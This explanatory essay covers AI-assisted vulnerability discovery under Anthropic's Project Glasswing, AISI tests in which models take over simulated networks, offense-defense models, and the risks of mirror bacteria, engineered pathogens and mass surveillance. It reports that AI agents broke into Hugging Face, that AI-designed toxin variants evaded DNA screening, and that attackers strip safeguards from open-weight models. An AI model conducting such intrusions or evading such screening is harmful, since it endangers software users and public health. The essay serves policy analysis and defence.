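A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone misuse it, for example to read private files. Anthropic claimed that AI could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that one was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Some sceptics said the talk of a model too dangerous to release was marketing.

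The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

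These networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI can also get into at least some real companies.

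### What the first users found

About 50 organisations received the model first, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

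Anthropic itself used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 91% to be real, but only 62% both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

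The number of fixes has stayed low. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, including some found by other Claude models. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12% of those reported. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger had 217 by November. It is unclear why this is so far below Anthropic's total of 629. Neither count includes most of the fixes that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products.

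Outsiders can't easily check the claims either. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unrepaired vulnerability would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report, about a fifth of the total. The fingerprint lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details, but it doesn't show that the finding was correct.

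Anthropic says that 94% of the findings its reviewers checked were real. That figure includes vulnerabilities that someone had already reported and others that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because it had counted many vulnerabilities more than once, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. One project is a small sample, but his experience suggests that the total of 37,966 greatly overstates the number of dangerous flaws.

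### Why more searching helps attackers first

Long before AI could do this work, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and then increase A and D in the same proportion. If F rises, the extra investment has favoured attack.

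Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment in finding undiscovered software vulnerabilities favours attack at first and defence later. When both sides search only a little, the attacker can use whatever the defender has missed, but as both search more, the defender eventually covers nearly everything. They compare this to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. They doubt that missile defence works this way, but think defence against drone swarms might.

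In a simple model, a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and the attacker and the defender each find any given one with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes every vulnerability he finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p × (1 − p) of these, which is 9 if p is 0.1, 25 if p is 0.5, and 9 again if p is 0.9. Better search tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half of the vulnerabilities, and help the defender after that.

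Before AI, both sides were probably far to the left of the turning point. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model in which attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If the two sides searched independently and equally well, these overlaps would mean that each was finding less than a fifth of the vulnerabilities.

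AI may have moved defenders past the turning point in the code they have scanned. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post, estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools probably found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in that code. This is a personal guess, but it can be used to illustrate the benefit of a head start. If defenders find 75 of 100 vulnerabilities while attackers still find 10, attackers can use only two or three. Once attackers have equally good tools, they can use about 19, more than the 9 they could use when each side found 10. The real number would be lower if both sides used similar models, which would tend to find the same vulnerabilities.

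### Finding is faster than fixing

The simple model assumes that defenders immediately fix everything they find. If they fix only a fraction f of what they find, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − f × p) vulnerabilities.

| Share each side finds | Defenders fix everything they find | They fix half | They fix one-eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 75% | 19 | 47 | 68 |
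| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders fix no more than half of what they find, there is no turning point, and better search tools always help the attacker. The last column is close to the 12% that open-source maintainers had fixed by November. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent, but it is still far below half.

The main bottleneck is the people who check and fix vulnerabilities. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious vulnerability, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Reviewers had examined 6,376 findings by November, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check. Reviewing the remaining 28,000 or so would take more than four years at the average pace of the previous year.

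Companies can fix their own code much faster because they don't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to read a stranger's report. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests that paying maintainers would do more for open-source software than finding more flaws in it.

A fix also protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it shows attackers what was wrong. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a fix gives an attacker "a complete blueprint". The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Yet organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting,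 according to a Moody's study that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

Attackers have so far lacked the time to exploit most published vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports that about 4,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025 had the highest severity rating, while the US cybersecurity agency added only about 240 vulnerabilities of any kind to its list of those under attack. AI could remove this time limit by doing the attackers' work.

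Some equipment will never receive a fix, because manufacturers stop supporting old devices and many industrial machines can't accept updates. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, attackers will concentrate on old software that defenders can't reliably repair. Operators also have reason to be careful with updates, since a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024.

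New code also adds vulnerabilities. If a company removes 90 of its 100 vulnerabilities and its next release adds 50, it has 60. If it also catches 90% of the new ones before release, it has 15. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before release, so customers never receive the flaws it catches and don't have to install fixes for them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this race over time. In its starting case, defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster than attacks grow, and the expected total is 34 successful exploits. When AI doubles the ability of both sides, attacks grow faster than defenders can find vulnerabilities, and the expected total has no upper limit. But the model assumes that this doubling makes fixing six times as fast and finding only twice as fast, while Glasswing's results so far suggest that AI speeds up finding more than fixing.

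### What favours each side

Software vulnerabilities are only one part of the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. He concluded that no single answer applies to the whole field.

Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, while defenders have to keep their systems running during repairs and often need approval for changes. But defenders design and can monitor their own networks, outnumber attackers, and can prepare to recover from successful attacks. Slow repairs under Glasswing suggest that the need to keep systems running and get changes approved will matter more as AI speeds up everything else.

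An attacker can try many times and needs only one success, but a successful attempt has to get through every layer of defence. The two arguments are therefore compatible. If there are five layers, and each independently fails to stop an attempt 10% of the time, an attacker who tries 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. Doubling the number of attempts raises this to 18%. If better AI instead doubles each layer's failure rate to 20%, the chance rises to 96%.

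*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a similar result for speed. The chance of a breach depends less on the number of attacks than on how quickly defenders detect an intruder relative to how quickly the intruder gets past them. Defenders can improve that ratio by adding delays, such as requiring a person to approve a large transfer. Attackers often move slowly to avoid detection, so AI may speed them up less than it seems.

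Small organisations are in the weakest position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest, and many companies don't. Until now, small firms with poor security have been fairly safe because skilled attackers had more profitable targets. AI agents could make it worthwhile to attack everyone. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* therefore predicts that defenders will eventually win the search for software flaws, but that AI intrusions could remain a serious problem for much longer.

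### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed AISI's 32-step network test in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

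A competitor can also restrict its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI classified it as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The head start ends when an open-weight model catches up, because attackers can remove its safeguards. If Chinese open-weight models trailed by about seven months in hacking, as they did in general ability, attackers could have had a model as good as Mythos Preview by about November 2026. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a model seven months behind could complete tasks about a third as long as those the leading model could complete.

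The evidence on hacking itself is mixed. Z.ai claims to have matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but the claim is unverified and covers only finding flaws. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found a clear gap. Finding a flaw is easier than carrying out a long attack, so open-weight models may catch up at finding flaws well before they catch up at long attacks.

Seven months is barely enough time to fix a vulnerability and get the fix installed. Under the industry's usual rules, a finder keeps a vulnerability secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer fixes it. If users then take three months to install the fix, the whole process can take six months. A large company that started in April could finish in time, but a volunteer who received a report in October could not.

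Defenders could keep an advantage by always using a newer model than attackers have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that this stops working when a field approaches a limit and better models add little. In software, such a limit may help defenders. If nearly all of a program's vulnerabilities can be found, a defender who finds and fixes them leaves little for attackers to exploit, however good their model is.

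### Who is protected first

Under staged access, a private company decides whose software gets repaired first. Anthropic's first choices were mostly large American technology companies. This choice is defensible because billions of people use their products and benefit from the fixes. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

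Choosing by size leaves out local hospitals and small water companies, which depend on old equipment that their suppliers may never fix. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the best tools, and by June it had given about 200 of them access. The chosen companies gain a commercial advantage, because a bank or cloud provider can advertise security that its competitors had no chance to match. Exclusive access to hacking ability could also help a small group seize power.

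Governments can override the company's choice. In 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign hospitals and power companies that rely on such a model therefore depend on the US government's decisions as well as Anthropic's.

Releasing the model to everyone would remove the favouritism but also arm attackers immediately. Anthropic has tried to share the benefits in other ways. It let partners pass their findings to regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. In August it began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive the results without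 direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

This is probably the best compromise so far, because it can protect many more organisations without giving each of them a tool for attacking others. But the fund consists of credits for AI services, according to The Next Web, and these don't pay a volunteer to spend two weeks on a repair. Anthropic also still sets the terms. A public body could instead set the order of access by how much harm an attack would cause and how little an organisation can do to protect itself, which would give small hospitals and water companies earlier access.

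## Mirror bacteria and engineered pathogens

Nobody can update people's immune systems overnight the way a company can update software, so people might have no good response to a new pathogen that escaped every natural defence. The most extreme candidate biologists have described is the mirror bacterium, a hypothetical cell built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

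### Handed molecules

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed molecules and proteins from left-handed ones.

A cell made only of mirror molecules should work as well as an ordinary one if it had suitable food. But it would interact differently with ordinary life, because molecules in living things recognise each other by shape, and mirror molecules fit ordinary ones poorly, as a left hand fits a right-hand glove. Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror molecules, gives the example of mirror glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because the body's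 enzymes can't process it (Zhu, 2025).

Evolution couldn't turn ordinary bacteria into mirror bacteria, because it works through small changes and would have to reverse all the important molecules at once. Mirror bacteria would therefore exist only if people built them.

### Why natural defences might fail

The human immune system deals with most bacteria in stages. Receptors detect molecules common to bacteria and signal an infection. White blood cells then swallow the bacteria, cut up their proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells produce antibodies. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that mirror bacteria would probably disrupt every stage. The receptors wouldn't fit the mirror bacteria's molecules, the white blood cells' enzymes couldn't cut up their proteins properly, and the cells that make antibodies would receive neither the signal nor the protein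 pieces.

As a rough guide to the result, Cooper and Sweere point to rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. These disorders cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would have no special means of invading the body, but ordinary bacteria often get in through small injuries, and people stay healthy because the immune system removes them. Neither author is neutral. Cooper signed the main scientific warning about mirror life, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions of the risk.

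Mirror bacteria might also lack natural enemies. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else, but they couldn't reproduce in a cell that can't read their genes. Microscopic predators might swallow mirror bacteria but fail to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. Even a slow-growing population can spread if few members die. If it added 10% a day and lost 5%, it would double in about two weeks.

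### The warning of 2024

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) made the first thorough assessment of these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. They concluded that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They also couldn't rule out that the bacteria would invade many ecosystems and infect a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

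They doubted that any laboratory could make the work safe. Scientists might make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and someone else could build a version without it. Physical containment also fails sometimes. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which people caused exposures to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. Health authorities can usually contain a leak of an ordinary pathogen, but a leak of mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

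The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror bacteria could mass-produce mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make such molecules in other ways. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

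They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Members of the group later estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. British experts the government consulted in January 2025 said it was at least decades away, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

### Sceptical replies

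Zhu considers mirror organisms "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of components that must all work together. Nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu would treat the first such cell as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and governments would still have time to act. He declared competing interests, but his account of the difficulty fits the other estimates. Relying on the checkpoint is riskier, because it assumes the later steps will also be slow.

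The danger is also uncertain. Zhu notes that bacterial sugars are less uniform in handedness than proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. The British experts pointed out that the molecular mismatch that might hide mirror bacteria from the immune system might also stop them from harming human cells. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that much of the concern remains speculative (*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, 2026).

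There is some direct evidence of an immune response in mice, which produced antibodies after receiving an experimental anthrax vaccine containing mirror-form amino acids. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), who describe the vaccine in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. That seems right, because although the sceptics give good reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is certain, nobody could test the worst case safely, and the possible benefits are too small to justify trying.

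### What scientific bodies have decided

Most bodies that have considered mirror life agree with the warning. At a conference at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating it, according to Think Global Health. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium, and several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for agreed red lines and a global forum. These recommendations and funding decisions don't bind governments or private companies.

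Some scientists want a more flexible approach than a ban. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025) summarises a proposal by John Evans and four colleagues for decision points at which reviewers would reassess the research. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend that the United States start work on laws and treaties now, because these take a long time. Think Global Health knows of no current project to make mirror bacteria, so a ban today would disrupt very little. Agreeing on one would become harder once a company or an army had a programme to protect.

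### What an intelligence explosion would change

Most estimates of how soon mirror life could be created assume roughly today's pace of research. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from December 2024, says that creating mirror life would take a decade even with a massive effort, and decades on the present course. The post explicitly leaves out any acceleration from AI. It attributes much of the delay to a shortage of researchers and money. AI systems that can do research could greatly enlarge that workforce.

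If AI made all the necessary research ten times faster, ten years of work would take one year. If five of those ten years were laboratory work that AI couldn't speed up, the total would be five and a half. Governments might negotiate a treaty in that time, but probably not in one year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI is little help so far, because models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from.

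AI could also reduce the skill required. Suppose one person in a million would deliberately release a catastrophic pathogen if able to make one. If 1,000 people can make one, there is a 0.1% chance that any of them would release it, but if ten million can, about ten would. The UN advisory board similarly warns that falling costs could widen the range of people who might try to make mirror life. But ordinary viruses are much easier to make than mirror bacteria, so individuals would probably misuse AI to make ordinary pathogens first.

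### How much AI helps now

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resembled the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

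The researchers estimated that AI made success on individual tasks about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight hindrance or a large benefit. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect on the full sequence. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

AI seems to help much more with biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of four tests. Lack of manual skill may therefore be the main remaining obstacle. It would shrink if a model could correct a person's technique by video or direct a laboratory robot.

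Neither study can settle how much today's models help, and the laboratory trial tested models far weaker than the current ones. On the trend that Chan and colleagues report, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled about five times in the 15 months after the trial. That trend mostly concerns software, so it doesn't mean that AI became 32 times more useful in a laboratory. Since mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have released their strongest models with extra biological safeguards as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

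AI may already be more useful to specialists. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of them worked. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect people from the model's training data.

### Screening DNA orders

People who make a virus from its genetic sequence usually buy the DNA, so suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. The suppliers' software compares each order with known hazards. AI makes this screening harder because it can design proteins that do the same job as a known toxin but have a different sequence.

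In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and tested whether four DNA screening programs would catch them. One program missed more than three-quarters of them. After an update, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they don't know how many would have been harmful.

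The result is encouraging because suppliers received the update before the study appeared. But the software will need more updates as design tools improve, and it offers no protection if a customer can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening could work better against mirror life, because very few people have a reason to buy long mirror DNA. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* is among those calling for such screening.

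### One release against many defences

A delay in detecting an outbreak gives the attacker a large advantage. Suppose a new virus infects 100 people and the number of cases doubles every five days. There would be 6,400 cases after 30 days and about 400,000 after 60, so detecting the virus on day 30 instead of day 60 would leave health workers with one sixty-fourth as many people to trace.

Doctors may miss the early cases if the symptoms resemble flu. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in sewage samples, which can reveal an unfamiliar virus even when no one knows what to look for. The British experts warned that current surveillance methods would miss mirror life because they detect only molecules with natural handedness. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a light-based test.

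Vaccines take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. Governments have since set a target of 100 days, but cases that doubled every five days would grow a millionfold in that time unless something else slowed them. Using AI to design vaccines faster would save little of that time, since designing a Covid vaccine took only days.

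Until then, people need defences that work against any pathogen. A respirator filters particles by their physical properties, so it can block a pathogen that nobody has identified. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air with light that barely penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that such lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98% within five minutes. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation.

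These defences don't have to be perfect, unlike a shield against nuclear missiles. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak grows. If respirators prevent half of those infections and cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, each infected person infects an average of 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

| Defence | Engineered virus | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sequencing can find unfamiliar viruses | Present methods would miss them |
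| Respirators, filters and far-ultraviolet light | Work whatever the virus is | Should work equally well |
| Drugs | Often none at first | A few existing antibiotics should work, but with little help from the immune system |
| Vaccines | 11 months for Covid, with a target of 100 days | Nobody has one, and mRNA vaccines would not work |
| Ending the outbreak | Possible if each person infects fewer than one other | Bacteria in soil and water could keep infecting people |

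The last row shows why defence might fail altogether against mirror bacteria. People could protect hospitals and homes, but Cooper and Sweere think it would be essentially impossible to remove the bacteria from the environment. Garfinkel and Dafoe hope that defenders of software will eventually find nearly every flaw, but finding the flaws would help little here, because nobody could repair the immune systems of every threatened species. Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria is therefore a much better defence than anything people could do after a release.

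### Building protection first

If attack and defence will both improve, people could try to develop the defences sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster work on cleaner air, vaccines and secure software. He also argues that people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful ruler.

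This approach suits pandemics well because many of the defences already exist and have few harmful uses. They also take time to produce, so governments need to stockpile them before an intelligence explosion. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for 340 million Americans would cost about $10 billion, less than 6% of what the Pentagon expects to spend on Golden Dome. A stockpile would still need replacement parts, and people would have to wear the respirators.

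Attack and defence are harder to separate in research. Studying how a virus escapes immunity can help people design a vaccine or a worse virus. An AI system that does biology well could do both, so speeding up defensive research may also speed up attack. Respirators and air filters avoid this problem because making them requires no new knowledge of pathogens.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

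In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if no such defence were enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use such bombs, so cities could hardly survive.

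Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

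Mirror bacteria resemble Nick Bostrom's black ball in that a single release could harm everyone. Unlike his easy nuclear bomb, they are very hard to make, but an intelligence explosion could make them easier to create.

Bostrom expects that neither stopping technology altogether nor changing everyone's motives would be enough, so he examines preventive policing and strong global governance. The policing would have to be able to stop almost anyone from using the technology. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. Strong global governance would also be necessary, because one country that refused to take part could endanger all the others.

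### The danger of the remedy

The system that Bostrom describes would also be ideal for a tyrant. Facial recognition already helps China's government contain protest, and a worldwide system would leave dissidents nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government might be more likely to become totalitarian and stay that way, because it would have no freer neighbours. Bostrom acknowledges that both remedies could make abuse worse.

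Whether total surveillance is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, which nobody knows. Suppose the chance is 1% a year and surveillance would cut it to 0.1%. Over a century, the risk would fall from 63% to about 10%. Even if surveillance had a 20% chance of producing a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it would be worth having. But if the yearly chance started at 0.1% and fell to 0.01%, surveillance would reduce the risk over a century by only about 9 percentage points, and the 20% chance of tyranny would be the greater danger.

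False alarms would be an even bigger problem than in the estimate for China, because far fewer people plan such attacks than plan protests. With 800 attackers among eight billion people, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would give officials a thousand innocent people to investigate for each attacker.

### Attempts to avoid the choice

Governments could monitor a few essential supplies instead of everyone. DNA screening, for example, affects only people who order DNA. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, encrypts orders before checking them, so it can identify a hazard without reading the rest of the order. In *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020), Ben Garfinkel suggests that AI might similarly search private data and show officials only evidence of serious crimes. That would protect innocent people's privacy better than human inspectors could. But whoever controlled the AI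 could change what it searched for, so courts or several rival institutions would have to share control of it.

AI developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from a small model's training data. This didn't reduce the model's general abilities, and it remained poor at the subject even after they trained it further on 300 million tokens of such material. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and larger models might be able to infer what the missing texts contained.

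These measures threaten freedom much less than a camera on every person would, and together with respirators and cleaner air they are probably the best way to reduce the risk from engineered viruses. Governments would also need to ban the creation of mirror bacteria, but few people would have to give up anything they now do. Such narrow controls are effective only while the dangerous work requires rare supplies or expert help. If AI let people do it alone with common equipment, governments would again have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the risk.
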